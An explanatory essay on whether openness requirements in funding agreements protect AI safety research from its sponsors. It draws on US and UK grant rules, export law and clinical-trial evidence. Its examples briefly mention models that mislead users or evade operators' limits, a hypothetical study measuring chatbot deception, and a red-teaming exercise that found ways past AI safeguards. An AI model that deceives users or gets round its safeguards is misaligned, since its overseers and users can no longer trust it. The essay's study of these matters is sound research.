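# Whether openness requirements protect funded AI safety research from its sponsors

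## What an openness requirement is and how a sponsor can influence research

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of it is measurement, such as testing whether a model, the trained system inside a product like a chatbot, will help someone attack a computer network, evade its operators' limits, or mislead its users. Governments, developers and foundations pay for much of this research, and it often needs access that only the model's developer can give. Each sponsor may have a stake in the results, since a developer has a product to sell, a government has a policy to defend, and a foundation may have spent years arguing that the danger is real.

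One proposed safeguard is an openness requirement, a condition of funding that obliges researchers to do at least one of three things: keep their work unclassified, publish it, or let outsiders check it. The reasoning is that a sponsor who cannot keep a result secret has less to gain from pressuring the researchers. How far that holds depends on which part of the study the sponsor tries to influence. "Sponsor" here means anyone who pays for the research or supplies something it cannot do without, so a developer that lends its model to a university is a sponsor even if it provides no money.

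### Unclassified, published, open to checking

A study can meet one of the three conditions and fail the others. Classification is a government's formal, legally enforced restriction of information on national-security grounds. An unclassified report lacks that restriction but may still be unpublished. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Distribution Statement* lists six labels for US military technical documents, and only label A clears a document for public release. Officials can use labels B to E to limit unclassified reports to government agencies, or to agencies and their contractors. One accepted reason is that a report contains test results on a commercial product and that disclosure might unfairly help or hurt the manufacturer. A safety test of a commercial AI model seems to fit that description.

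Civilian agencies can also leave reports unpublished. In October 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US standards agency, ran a two-day exercise with the company Humane Intelligence at a security conference in Virginia, where about 40 researchers tried to get past the safeguards of several AI systems. They found 139 new ways to do so, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A participant confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the finished report was never published. The reported reason was fear of a clash with the incoming Trump administration; NIST declined to comment. Neither account mentions classification.

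Publishing a finding does not guarantee its auditability, the degree to which an outsider can check it against the data, the methods and the model tested. Meta, the owner of Facebook, shared data with academics through a programme called Social Science One. Several papers had appeared before anyone discovered that the data lacked a large share of the users they should have covered. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that the academics had nothing else to check Meta's data against, and add that nothing indicates the fault was deliberate. Even a careful reader of the published papers could not have caught the problem.

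Research can also be checked without being published. The US government sponsors a peer-reviewed journal for cybersecurity research that the public may not read. NITRD's *Journal of Sensitive Cyber Research and Engineering (JSCoRE)*, a call for reviewers from the federal programme that coordinates computing research, describes the journal as the first of its kind. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Forum for Classified Research on Cybersecurity*, the intelligence community created it in 2013. The National Security Agency released redacted tables of contents for three volumes after a freedom-of-information request. But a government that pays for research and also decides who holds a security clearance is choosing its own critics, so it is a stretch to call the checking "outside".

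The conditions partly depend on each other, since nobody can lawfully publish a report that is still classified, only a summary or a redacted version. Open checking also doesn't automatically favour the truth. David Michaels, a public-health professor at George Washington University, gave an example at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). US government scientists had linked diesel exhaust to lung cancer in miners. A US law entitles anyone to the raw data of federally funded studies. By Michaels's account, the diesel industry's consultants used that law to get the data, then changed the parameters and turned a positive result into a negative one.

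### Sponsor capture

Sponsor capture is a lasting tilt of research towards the sponsor's interests, whether or not anyone intends it. The term is adapted from regulatory capture, in which a regulator advances the interests of the industry it oversees, or of another special interest, instead of the public's; *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) takes this definition from Daniel Carpenter and David Moss. Sponsor capture affects researchers rather than holders of public power, though a regulator who relies on tilted studies may also end up advancing the sponsor's interests.

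In *Preventing Economists' Capture*, the economist Luigi Zingales (2014) argues that regulators need not be corrupt to be captured. Ordinary economic incentives are enough, and illegal conduct would be easier to fight. He then asks why academics should be immune. Data that nobody else has are a great advantage in a competitive field, and to get them from companies or political authorities, an economist has to build a reputation for treating the source nicely. The argument applies with little change to AI safety researchers who want access to an unreleased model.

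A sponsor can capture research even when the researchers report every number truthfully. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe industrial selection, in which a company chooses among honest scientists who use different methods, and funds those whose methods tend to give answers it welcomes, without interfering in their work. Those scientists' careers prosper, and their methods spread.

Honest errors, such as coding mistakes, are about as likely to hurt the sponsor as to help it, so they should roughly cancel out over many studies. Captured research consistently favors the sponsor, so the bias is easier to see across a whole field than in any one paper.

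*Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) adopts the US Institute of Medicine's definition of a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly sway professional judgment. A group that takes a developer's grant therefore has a conflict of interest from the day it signs. It is captured only if the grant does unduly sway its judgment, which may never happen.

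Researchers disagree about whether political and ideological motives belong in the same category as financial ones. Bero and Grundy would exclude a scientist's personal beliefs, because beliefs push different people in different directions and one person's beliefs have limited reach, whereas sponsorship amplifies a single viewpoint across a field. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on bodies that would check AI systems, counts political and ideological conflicts alongside financial ones and warns that they are harder to identify and contain. The disagreement matters less for sponsors, because a ministry or foundation with an aim and a budget can push many researchers the same way at once, which is what worries Bero and Grundy about companies. How hard such sponsors push in practice is much less certain, because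 most of the measured evidence is about industry.

### Four funding settings

With an external grant, a sponsor pays researchers outside its own organisation. ARIA's *Funded projects*, for instance, presents the outside teams that this British government research agency supports in its Safeguarded AI programme. External grants are the natural setting for an openness requirement because the two parties sign an agreement and can write the requirement into it. What these agreements promise varies a good deal.

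In-house research is research by the sponsor's own staff. They have no grant agreement that gives them a right to publish, so openness depends on law or the employer's policy and can lapse. The small US government division that assesses new AI systems has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

In a commissioned evaluation, an outside body tests a model at the developer's invitation, paid or unpaid. Some of these bodies send embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer with access to internal systems and staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators keep full editorial control and refuse any payment that depends on the outcome. But the developer can influence the work well before a report is written. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*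 (2026) reported that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the teams that assess it.

A philanthropic grant comes from a foundation or a private donor, either of which may have close ties to a developer. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took no revenue directly from developers in 2025, but 32 per cent of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. The figures are public because Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* commits it to disclosing them.

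### Five points of influence in one study

A university group, for example, might be funded to measure how often a chat model deceives its users. A government agency pays the salaries and the developer supplies the model, so the group has two sponsors. The influence described below does not require either sponsor to act in bad faith.

Lisa Bero, a researcher at the University of Colorado who studies bias in medicine, described to the National Academies workshop a "cycle of bias" with four places where bias can enter: the question, the method, the conduct of the study, and publication. For AI research, it helps to divide the cycle slightly differently and count five places, with analysis listed separately and the decision whether to renew money and access when they run out also included.

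A sponsor can first influence research by choosing the question and the researcher. The agency's call for proposals might define deception as stating a false fact that an encyclopaedia could correct. That definition leaves out cases where a model falsely tells a user it has finished a job. The group can then do flawless work and find a low rate of deception. *The Science for Profit Model*, an account of how corporations influence science, describes research of this sort, which may use sound methods but is sure to produce "safe" results for the sponsor because of its focus.

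A sponsor can also influence research through access and design. The developer might tighten the model's safeguards for the weeks of the test and relax them afterwards. Something similar happened in 2020, when Meta and a team of academics studied how misleading and inflammatory content affected democratic processes. During the study, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content on its platforms. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that the journals' editors and reviewers did not know about the measures when the work came out. They compare the measures to fitting air filters to factories only while someone is measuring the pollution. Meta may have had other reasons for the measures, but the effect on the study was the same. Design can favour a sponsor even when nothing is hidden. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in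 which most industry-funded drug trials compared the product with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of itself, rather than with a rival's drug that might have done better.

A sponsor can also influence a study less visibly, through choices made in the analysis. Suppose the group's graders read 1,000 conversations and mark 60 as plainly deceptive and 90 as doubtful. If the group counts the doubtful ones as deceptive, the rate is 15 per cent. If it drops them from the sample, the rate is 60 out of 910, or 6.6 per cent. A scientist from the developer who sits in on the analysis could in good faith argue for dropping them.

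Real disputes can be about more technical rules, such as those for statistical significance. In the research on Meta and the 2020 election, votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6 per cent among people who withdrew from the platform. The p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no real effect, was 0.015, below the customary limit of 0.05. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made, it rose to 0.076, and the effect no longer counted as significant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that Meta's studies of its platform's benefits had used looser rules, in one case a limit of 0.1. The correction is good practice, since anyone who tests enough outcomes will find a fluke, but readers should be concerned when possible harms are held to a stricter rule than benefits.

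At the release stage, a sponsor with a right of pre-publication review (reading the draft before anyone else) could hold the deception paper until the developer has replaced the model, when the finding would describe a product that nobody uses.

The last point of influence is the renewal of money or access, where sponsors may affect the research without doing anything. The group wants to test the developer's next model on the day it appears. It knows that the developer grants early access as it pleases, so it chooses a milder title. Adrian Hernandez, a clinical researcher at Duke University, told the National Academies workshop that the influence of future sponsors is much harder to track or predict than that of present ones. He gave the example of a dataset he was left with as a young academic after a very large trial. The original sponsor had lost interest in it, but other companies or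 agencies might want it, and he saw how he might drift towards the questions they would like.

### Prevent, expose or leave untouched

At each of these points, an openness requirement can prevent a sponsor's action, expose it, or leave it untouched. It prevents the action if it makes that action a breach of the agreement. It exposes the action if the agreement still allows it but an outsider could discover it from what the researchers must release. It leaves the action untouched if nothing in the released material would show it.

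A publication right lets researchers publish without the sponsor's approval, so in the deception study the agency could not hold back the paper. If the researchers also had to release the graded conversations, someone could still leave the 90 doubtful ones out of the result, but a reader could put them back and get 15 per cent. If the developer secretly tightened its safeguards for the test, the released conversations would not reveal it, because they would look like those of a well-behaved model.

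Small differences in the wording of an openness requirement can determine whether it prevents a sponsor's influence or only exposes it. Developers and evaluators spent the autumn of 2026 negotiating over who controls the evaluators' reports. OpenAI told Reuters, for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, that evaluators may disclose whether it has made major redactions. Readers would then know that material had been removed, but they still couldn't read it.

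Exposure might prevent sponsors from influencing research if they expect to be discovered. The closest evidence concerns advisers who disclose their conflicts of interest, and it is mixed. Sunita Sah's research, summarised by the National Academies, found that disclosure reduced bias in medicine, where the professional norm is to put the patient first, but increased it in a financial setting with a norm of self-interest. The comparison is loose because an adviser who admits to a commission is in a different position from a laboratory that releases its data, but the findings are reason enough not to assume that exposure will prevent influence.

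The material researchers release may also omit any mention of their dealings with the sponsor. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* examines industry-funded research on secondhand smoke that was published in the ordinary way. It could reconstruct how the industry shaped such results only because millions of pages of internal tobacco company documents had become public. An openness rule that covered only the research paper would not have released those documents.

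## What funding agreements say about publication and secrecy

The best-known openness rule for US government research grants is National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan signed in September 1985. It limits what federal agencies may do to keep university research secret. It places no duty on researchers, so a group that never writes up its results doesn't violate it. An agency doesn't violate it either by funding only questions whose answers it expects to like. But an agency would go against the directive if it held back an unclassified university paper on, for example, how a chatbot deceives its users.

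### Classify it or leave it alone

The White House directive *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) covers fundamental research, which it defines as basic or applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share "broadly within the scientific community". The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design, production and "product utilization", whose results companies or governments ordinarily restrict.

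An agency that funds fundamental research can restrict the results only by classifying them. It must decide whether to do so before it awards a grant, contract or cooperative agreement, so a university that knows the agency plans to classify a project can turn the money down. The agency must also review its awards periodically for possible classification, so it could still try to classify a finding it dislikes. It would then have to go through a formal procedure and give national security as its reason.

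The reasoning dates from the Cold War, when American officials feared that the Soviet Union was collecting military technology from open university laboratories. In 1982 the Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation (NSF) sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study of the problem, led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Corson's panel concluded that a good deal of technology had reached the Soviet Union by many routes, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little. If so, secrecy on campus would have hurt American science without doing much to stop the leaks. The White House (1985) announced the policy in response to widespread concern that such controls would restrain scientific exchange. The directive also warns that a bigger problem might develop as government, universities and industry worked more closely together,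 as they now do in much AI safety research.

*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article published soon afterward in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that academics had relaxed too early because the directive and its cover memorandum left the administration a loophole. One gap is the exception for "applicable U.S. Statutes" in the directive's ban on other restrictions. A 2008 Department of Defense memorandum restating the policy widened that exception to include regulations and executive orders. The executive branch can issue these itself, whereas a statute has to pass Congress, so the later wording gives the government more ways around its own rule.

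The directive's definition of fundamental research is also a weak point, at least for AI safety. A university that studies why language models deceive people is clearly doing fundamental research. But if an agency pays the same university to test one company's product before a purchase, the agency could argue that the work is product utilization and that the directive doesn't apply.

The National Academies note that Ashton Carter, then an under secretary of defense, reaffirmed the 1985 directive in 2010. They add that a newer category, controlled unclassified information (CUI), has made the line between classified and unrestricted research less clear. CUI is unclassified material that agencies must protect under a law, regulation or government-wide policy, and the 1985 scheme had no such middle category. Because the directive is presidential policy, a later president could withdraw it without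 asking Congress. The idea behind it is still in use. In 2026, a US defence programme for AI research made fundamental research a condition of its awards.

### Why universities refuse a sponsor's veto

NSDD-189 doesn't bind private sponsors, so a developer is free to ask a university for the right to approve its papers. Export control, the body of law on sending sensitive goods and know-how abroad, gives universities a strong reason to refuse. COGR (2001), an association of research universities, traced the exclusion of university research from export controls to NSDD-189, though the directive never mentions export controls. The exclusion is in the export regulations, which, according to Stony Brook University, have followed the spirit of NSDD-189 in their definition of fundamental research.

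Suppose a developer pays a university group to study how attackers get past a model's safeguards, and one of the doctoral students is a foreign citizen without permanent residence in the United States. Under the Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules for commercial technology, giving her controlled technical information counts as an export to her home country, even if she never leaves the campus. This ordinarily isn't a problem for the group, because the regulations don't apply to the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish, provided they have accepted no restrictions on those results for proprietary or national-security reasons.

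The contract then arrives with a clause that lets the group publish only with the developer's written approval. If the university signs, it accepts a restriction on publication and so loses the exclusion for that project, even if the developer never refuses a paper. The university must then check the group's work against the government's lists of controlled technology. If any of the work is listed, the university may need a licence before the student can continue, and it risks penalties if it gets this wrong.

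The effect of losing the exclusion depends on the subject of the research. Much AI research involves nothing on the control lists, and losing the exclusion then means little more than paperwork. But a university that signs many research contracts would rather not check each one, and it has other reasons to object to publication restrictions, such as students who need to publish their theses. DARPA, the US defence research agency, evidently expects universities to object. Its *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, asks which government terms typically keep them from signing within 30 days, and gives publication restrictions as one of its two examples.

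A sponsor can still keep some control without the university losing its exclusion. The university can let the sponsor check a draft for confidential information the sponsor supplied, or delay a paper briefly while someone files a patent. The exclusion also covers only the research results, so a developer that lends an unreleased model can demand secrecy about the model. It may be hard to explain a safety finding without describing the model that produced it, so a clause that looks like routine trade secret protection could remove the part of a paper that readers most need.

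This protection works because letting a sponsor veto publication would harm a university with many foreign students. It would do much less harm to a small nonprofit evaluator whose staff are all US citizens, and British universities are subject to different export law.

### What public-access rules require

NSDD-189 keeps agencies from blocking a paper, while public-access rules govern who can read it once it is published. In August 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy told federal agencies to make the research they fund free to read as soon as it is published. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Comment RE* (2026), a response to a proposed rewrite of US grant rules, treats this duty as covering the peer-reviewed paper and its supporting data. It also cites a May 2025 executive order that commits the government to transparent and reproducible research.

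"Supporting data" may not include everything the researchers collected. If the group in the imagined deception study dropped its 90 doubtful conversations, an agency might accept the remaining 910 as the data supporting the paper. A reader could then check the group's arithmetic but couldn't redo the analysis with the missing conversations included.

The duty also applies only if there is a paper, so a group that never writes up its study owes the public no data from it. The Federation of American Scientists says that negative results go unpublished across every federal research funder. It wants a rule requiring grantees to release their results in a journal or public repository within 12 months of the end of a project, including null results, where the study found no effect. In AI safety, a null result may mean that a safeguard didn't work or that a model lacked a dangerous ability people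 had feared, and either would be worth knowing.

Code and correspondence are mostly outside the duty as well. The 2022 memorandum doesn't require researchers to release code, although an agency may add that requirement. Its definition of data excludes laboratory notebooks, preliminary analyses and messages between colleagues, where a sponsor's suggestions would most likely appear. A grant to a university also can't oblige a developer to keep the tested model available. If the developer withdraws it, outsiders can reanalyse the data but can't run the test again.

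### AI Forge

DARPA and the NSF launched AI Forge in June 2026 to fund university research on interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does), control (keeping a model within set limits) and adversarial robustness (making a model hold up under attack). DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes a forum in which universities, companies and government bodies fund, guide and manage the projects together, with universities providing talent and companies providing models and computing power. Eight leading AI companies and more than 15 chief AI officers from defence, intelligence and other government bodies had already taken part in the workshop that defined the research challenges.

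DARPA's *AI Forge*, the programme's main page, says companies that join can gain credibility in national security and "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. A university that wins an award may therefore have a defence agency and several developers as sponsors, and those developers may later have to pass tests developed from the university's work.

Riverside Research runs the competition and negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. Awards last 12 months, and the first round was capped at $1.5 million per project. GovSignals, the company that operates the programme's website, answers applicants' questions in *About AI Forge*, which contains two terms that favour openness. All proposed work must satisfy the programme's fundamental-research requirement, which should bring it under NSDD-189. Teams should also release what they produce under a permissive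 open-source licence, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone who receives the material copy, change and share it.

The licence governs what people may do with a copy they already have, but it does not require anyone to give the public a copy. DARPA's request describes intellectual property that forum participants will share among themselves, "preferably" under such licences. The licence would, however, allow any forum member to post licensed code publicly.

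Other terms lean towards secrecy. DARPA asked universities whether they could support work with CUI and classified research, though it may not plan either for AI Forge, and the answers to applicants suggest that the first round avoids CUI. Universities must still meet basic security standards for federal contract information, which the government doesn't intend to release. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead projects, and foreign participants need approval to take part in the pitch stage. COGR read NSDD-189 as ruling out restrictions on who takes part in fundamental research, but DARPA seems to read it more narrowly.

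Neither DARPA's request nor GovSignals' answers contain a publication clause, a period for pre-publication review or grounds for termination. A university has to look for those in its subcontract. One risk there is "flow-down" clauses, which are terms in the government's agreement with the main contractor that the contractor must pass on to the organisations it hires. A restriction meant for Riverside's own work could reach a university this way. The university could object that NSDD-189 forbids the restriction, but it would first have to notice the clause and then negotiate its removal on a tight schedule.

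The timetable adds some pressure that a right to publish wouldn't remove. Teams demonstrate their results to the programme's Governing Council, which also chooses the winners, and new competitions should open about every six months. A team could easily be presenting one project to the council while asking it to fund the next. By late November 2026 the programme had a second set of challenges, listed in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. These included a fourth subject, AI assurance, which concerns how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change.

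### The British grants

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests AI models for the government and funds outside researchers. Its first grant programme has the clearest duty to publish of the three compared here. According to *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, the institute's list of questions and answers for applicants, grantees own what they create on condition that they make every reasonable effort to bring the knowledge to the public. They must also release any software under an open-source licence. NSDD-189 has no such requirements and leaves researchers free to publish nothing.

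The duty applies "unless otherwise agreed in writing" with UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that administers the grants. The answer on intellectual property doesn't limit when UKRI may agree to an exception or require it to announce one, so outsiders might never hear about it. The duty also has no deadline, so a grantee could spend a long time making reasonable efforts.

The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s Challenge Fund pays between £50,000 and £200,000 per project. Neither of its two public descriptions gives recipients a right to publish, and the detailed terms are in a Grant Funding Agreement that each recipient signs. The descriptions disagree about when recipients are paid. According to AISI's *Grants* page, it pays monthly in arrears, provided that researchers report on their milestones. According to the *AISI Challenge Fund* notice on the government's grants website,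 it pays at the end of the project, once it has approved a final evaluation report, with earlier part payments in some cases.

If AISI pays monthly, a dispute over the conclusions puts about a month of costs at risk, but if it pays at the end, a university could spend up to £200,000 of its own money before it learns whether AISI accepts the report. AISI may well use "approval" to mean only a check that the work was done, but the notice doesn't define the term. A researcher with a full right to publish would still hesitate to annoy a sponsor that hasn't paid yet.

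The table compares the published terms of the three programmes with the general position for US federal research grants. Where a term is listed as set by the agreement, the programme's public guidance doesn't specify it.

| | Systemic AI Safety Grants (UK) | Challenge Fund (UK) | AI Forge (US) | US federal research grants in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication right | Duty to make every reasonable effort to inform the public, unless UKRI agrees otherwise in writing | Grant Funding Agreement sets it | Work must be fundamental research; subcontract sets the rest | Agencies may not restrict unclassified fundamental research, except under statute |
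| Review period | UKRI's terms and conditions set it | Grant Funding Agreement sets it | Subcontract sets it | No general period |
| Confidentiality | UKRI's terms and conditions set it | Grant Funding Agreement sets it | Basic security for federal contract information | Classification, plus whatever statutes require |
| Data and code | Open-source licence for software; no separate term for data | Grant Funding Agreement sets it | Permissive open-source licence, Apache 2.0 preferred | Data supporting a published paper; code only if the agency asks |
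| Termination | UKRI's terms and conditions set it | Grant Funding Agreement sets it; payment depends on reports | Subcontract sets it | Limited grounds, which a 2026 proposal would widen |

Developers and foundations have no counterpart to NSDD-189. They can write any terms they like into a grant, and they have no general duty to disclose the agreement. A US private foundation must list the recipient, purpose and amount of each grant in a public tax return, but the return doesn't include the contract. Some donors attach no conditions. Transluce, for example, receives unrestricted gifts from employees of AI companies. Such a gift doesn't entitle the donor to suppress a report or the public to see one.

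### The proposed US grant rule

The US column of that table may change, because on 29 May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed revising its government-wide rules for federal grants. OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) gives the main goal as more transparency, accountability and oversight in the use of taxpayers' money. The changes that critics describe would make publication harder to pay for and grants much easier to end, though they wouldn't let an agency veto a paper.

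Grantees can now often charge journal fees to the grant. The proposal would allow this only if Congress or the agency had expressly approved the cost in advance. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that NSF awards alone carry $125 million to $185 million a year in publication costs. It argues that researchers would face conflicting policies, since the 2022 memorandum tells them to make papers free to read and most open-access journals charge authors for that. This probably overstates the problem, because researchers can often publish in a subscription journal and put the accepted manuscript in a public repository, and AI researchers post much of their work online for free. But agencies seem unsure what the rule would mean. The NSF's draft guidance disallows publication costs in one place, allows them in others, and also requires prompt publication of findings.

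The change to termination is more serious for a researcher with unwelcome results. Currently, an agency can end a grant if the researchers break its terms or fail to make progress, or if Congress cuts the funding. It can also end one that no longer serves the programme's goals, but only if the award listed that ground from the start. The proposal would let an agency end any award that doesn't serve its priorities or the national interest "as they exist at the time of the termination". The agency would have to give the researchers a brief summary of its reasons. The Federation reads the proposal as denying them an appeal if the termination is based on priorities. *OMB Calls for More Agency Discretion*, a law firm's summary, explains that OMB modelled the new termination power on the government's power to end procurement contracts for its own convenience. Akin's *Proposed 2 CFR Part 200 Changes*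 (2026) adds that an agency could suspend an award for up to 90 days if it judged that to be in its own best interest.

If the agency funding the deception study heard about embarrassing early results, it could end the grant and cite a change of priorities. The group would keep its right to publish, but if it had graded only 300 of its 1,000 conversations, the paper would be easy to dismiss. Outsiders would have very little chance of telling from a brief summary whether the agency had an honest reason. They have some chance under the current rules, which require the agency to make a finding, state the basis for it and defend it on appeal.

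OMB had planned for the rule to take effect on 1 October 2026. Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) reports that President Trump signed a stopgap funding law on 2 September that blocks the rule through 11 December. The Senate had passed the law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48. It also blocks any substantially similar rule, according to Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026). OMB has not dropped the proposal. In early November it announced consultations with tribal governments, and Legal 500's *Tribes* (2026) reports that OMB will consider their comments before it takes final action.

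If OMB finalizes the rule, researchers with existing grants may not know whether it applies to them. OMB's explanation implies that it would cover only new awards, but the Federation points out that the text leaves unclear whether the yearly renewal of an existing grant would bring that grant under the new terms. AI Forge teams may be at risk of termination whatever happens to the proposal, because DARPA's references to prime contractors and flow-down clauses suggest that their money comes through a procurement contract, and the government can already end most of those for convenience.

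## Withheld results: the evidence from clinical trials

Medicine has the longest record of testing openness rules, mostly on clinical trials, which compare treatments in human volunteers. The sponsor of a trial is often the company that makes the drug, much as an AI developer may pay for a test of its own model. In 2004 GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit over suppressing trial results that showed its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children, as Sim and Detmer recount in *Beyond Trial Registration* (2005). A sponsor in that position can mislead people without falsifying anything, by choosing which true results they see.

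### A worked example of selective release

Suppose a chat model deceives its users in 5 per cent of conversations. A sponsor pays 40 research groups to study the model separately, and each group draws 100 conversations at random and correctly counts the deceptive ones. The counts will differ by chance, so one group may find two cases and another eight. The sponsor then releases only the studies that found three cases or fewer.

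The chance that a study finds exactly k cases is C(100, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(100−k), where C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k conversations out of 100. That gives 0.6 per cent for no cases, 3.1 for one, 8.1 for two and 14.0 for three, or about 26 per cent in total. Roughly ten of the 40 studies are therefore published, and they report an average deception rate of about 2.4 per cent, less than half the true rate. The 30 unpublished studies average 5.9 per cent.

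Combining the published studies makes matters worse, because it would make a reader quite sure of a wrong answer. Together the studies cover 1,000 conversations with about 24 deceptions, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data) of about 1.5 to 3.5 per cent. One clue that results were withheld is that no published study found more than three deceptions, whereas about one in five should have if the true rate were 2.4 per cent. But with only ten studies, there is about a one in twelve chance that none would find more than three.

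Now suppose the sponsor must list every study in a public register before the study begins. Readers would see 40 entries and ten reports, so they would know that 30 studies were missing. They still wouldn't know whether the missing results were more or less alarming than the published ones. A foundation that wanted alarming findings could release only the studies with seven cases or more. Slightly under a quarter of the studies would appear, averaging 8 per cent, and the register would look almost the same.

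A publication right closes the gap if the researchers use it. If all 40 groups publish, the average returns to about 5 per cent. If only half of the 30 blocked groups publish, it is about 4.5 per cent.

Medicine has tried three rules against this sort of distortion. A right to publish removes the sponsor's veto. A duty to publish also covers researchers who could release a result but don't, because they are bored with it or fear losing the next grant. Registering studies in advance lets others see which ones are missing. If the entry states what the researchers will measure, it also exposes those who measure many things and report whichever came out best.

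### Do sponsors get the results they want?

The standard source on this is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. The review gathered 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

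Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, with a confidence interval of 1.17 to 1.37. If half of the other studies found a benefit, about 64 per cent of the industry-sponsored ones would have. Industry-sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Lundh and colleagues rate the evidence as moderate in quality for the first ratio and low for the second. On harms they could pool only four papers, and the confidence interval, 0.64 to 2.93, was too wide to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

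Sloppy methods don't seem to explain the difference. The reviewers found industry-sponsored studies no worse on randomisation, follow-up or selective reporting of outcomes, and better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment. They conclude that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results through biases that standard checklists miss. The causal wording is a little strong, since nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random, and companies may tend to test drugs they already have good reason to think will work.

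The review found that the conclusions of industry-sponsored papers agreed with their own results less often, at 0.83 times the rate of other papers. Publication exposes this kind of spin because anyone can compare a paper's results section with its conclusion. But publishing one trial does not reveal another that the company withheld.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* gives newer evidence of the same tendency, from 409 trials with industry money. The results favoured the sponsor's product in 92 per cent of the trials that industry alone funded and in 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. Heavily cited trials are unusual, and doctors may well cite successes more than failures. The comparison also includes no trials without industry money. Researchers had made the full protocol (the plan for the trial) available for 359 of the 409 trials,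 but the data for only five.

### The right to publish

*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined publication terms in trial protocols, which researchers file with an ethics committee before a trial starts. The protocols dated from 2000 to 2003 and came from six committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada. Of the 647 protocols with industry involvement, 456 mentioned a publication agreement. In 393 of those (86 per cent), the company could block a paper or at least read it before publication.

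That figure combines the right to disapprove a paper with the right to review it, because the wording in the protocols was too ambiguous for Kasenda and colleagues to separate them. The difference matters because researchers keep control of a paper when the sponsor can only comment on it. Kasenda and colleagues also describe an earlier Danish study of 88 protocols, which found that the industry sponsor could have prevented publication in half of the trials.

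Kasenda and colleagues didn't ask researchers whether a company had ever used its veto to stop them publishing, but their figures allow a rough comparison. Researchers had published 61 per cent of the trials in which the company could review or disapprove a paper, and 72 per cent of those without such terms. The difference is consistent with companies sometimes blocking papers. But only 39 trials had no such terms, too few to rule out chance, and academics rather than companies ran most of them.

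The journal articles rarely revealed these terms. Of the 268 published trials with a known agreement, 197 led to articles that didn't mention it. Another 25 articles suggested that the authors had been free to publish, but in 18 of those cases the protocol contained a restriction, so a reader who had only the article would have been misled about the sponsor's power. Kasenda and colleagues suggest recording the publication agreement in the protocol and the trial's register entry. That seems an easy fix, and a funder of AI research could copy it.

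Sponsors can also influence a paper without invoking a veto or any other contract clause, because an employee who co-authors it can soften the wording. Company employees co-authored two thirds of the published articles, including 14 of the 37 whose authors reported unrestricted publication rights.

Universities can refuse to give sponsors a veto. In a 2004 survey of US medical schools, also summarised by Kasenda and colleagues, about 85 per cent of the 107 respondents said they would reject a contract that let the sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish, and the rest would have allowed it. All of this evidence is around twenty years old, and journals have since demanded more disclosure, so current contracts may be better.

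### The duty to publish

In 2015 the World Health Organization called for every trial to make its methods and results available. Goldacre (2015), in *How to Get All Trials Reported*, welcomed the statement because it gave campaigners an unambiguous standard to cite whenever someone withheld a trial. The United States already had a stronger measure, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, which requires those responsible for certain trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the public US register, within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, can fine them more than $10,000 a day for each trial they fail to report on time.

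The government took a decade to settle which trials the law covered. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, then checked all 4,209 trials they could identify as due to report results by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of them, or 41 per cent, and had posted results, whether on time or late, for 64 per cent.

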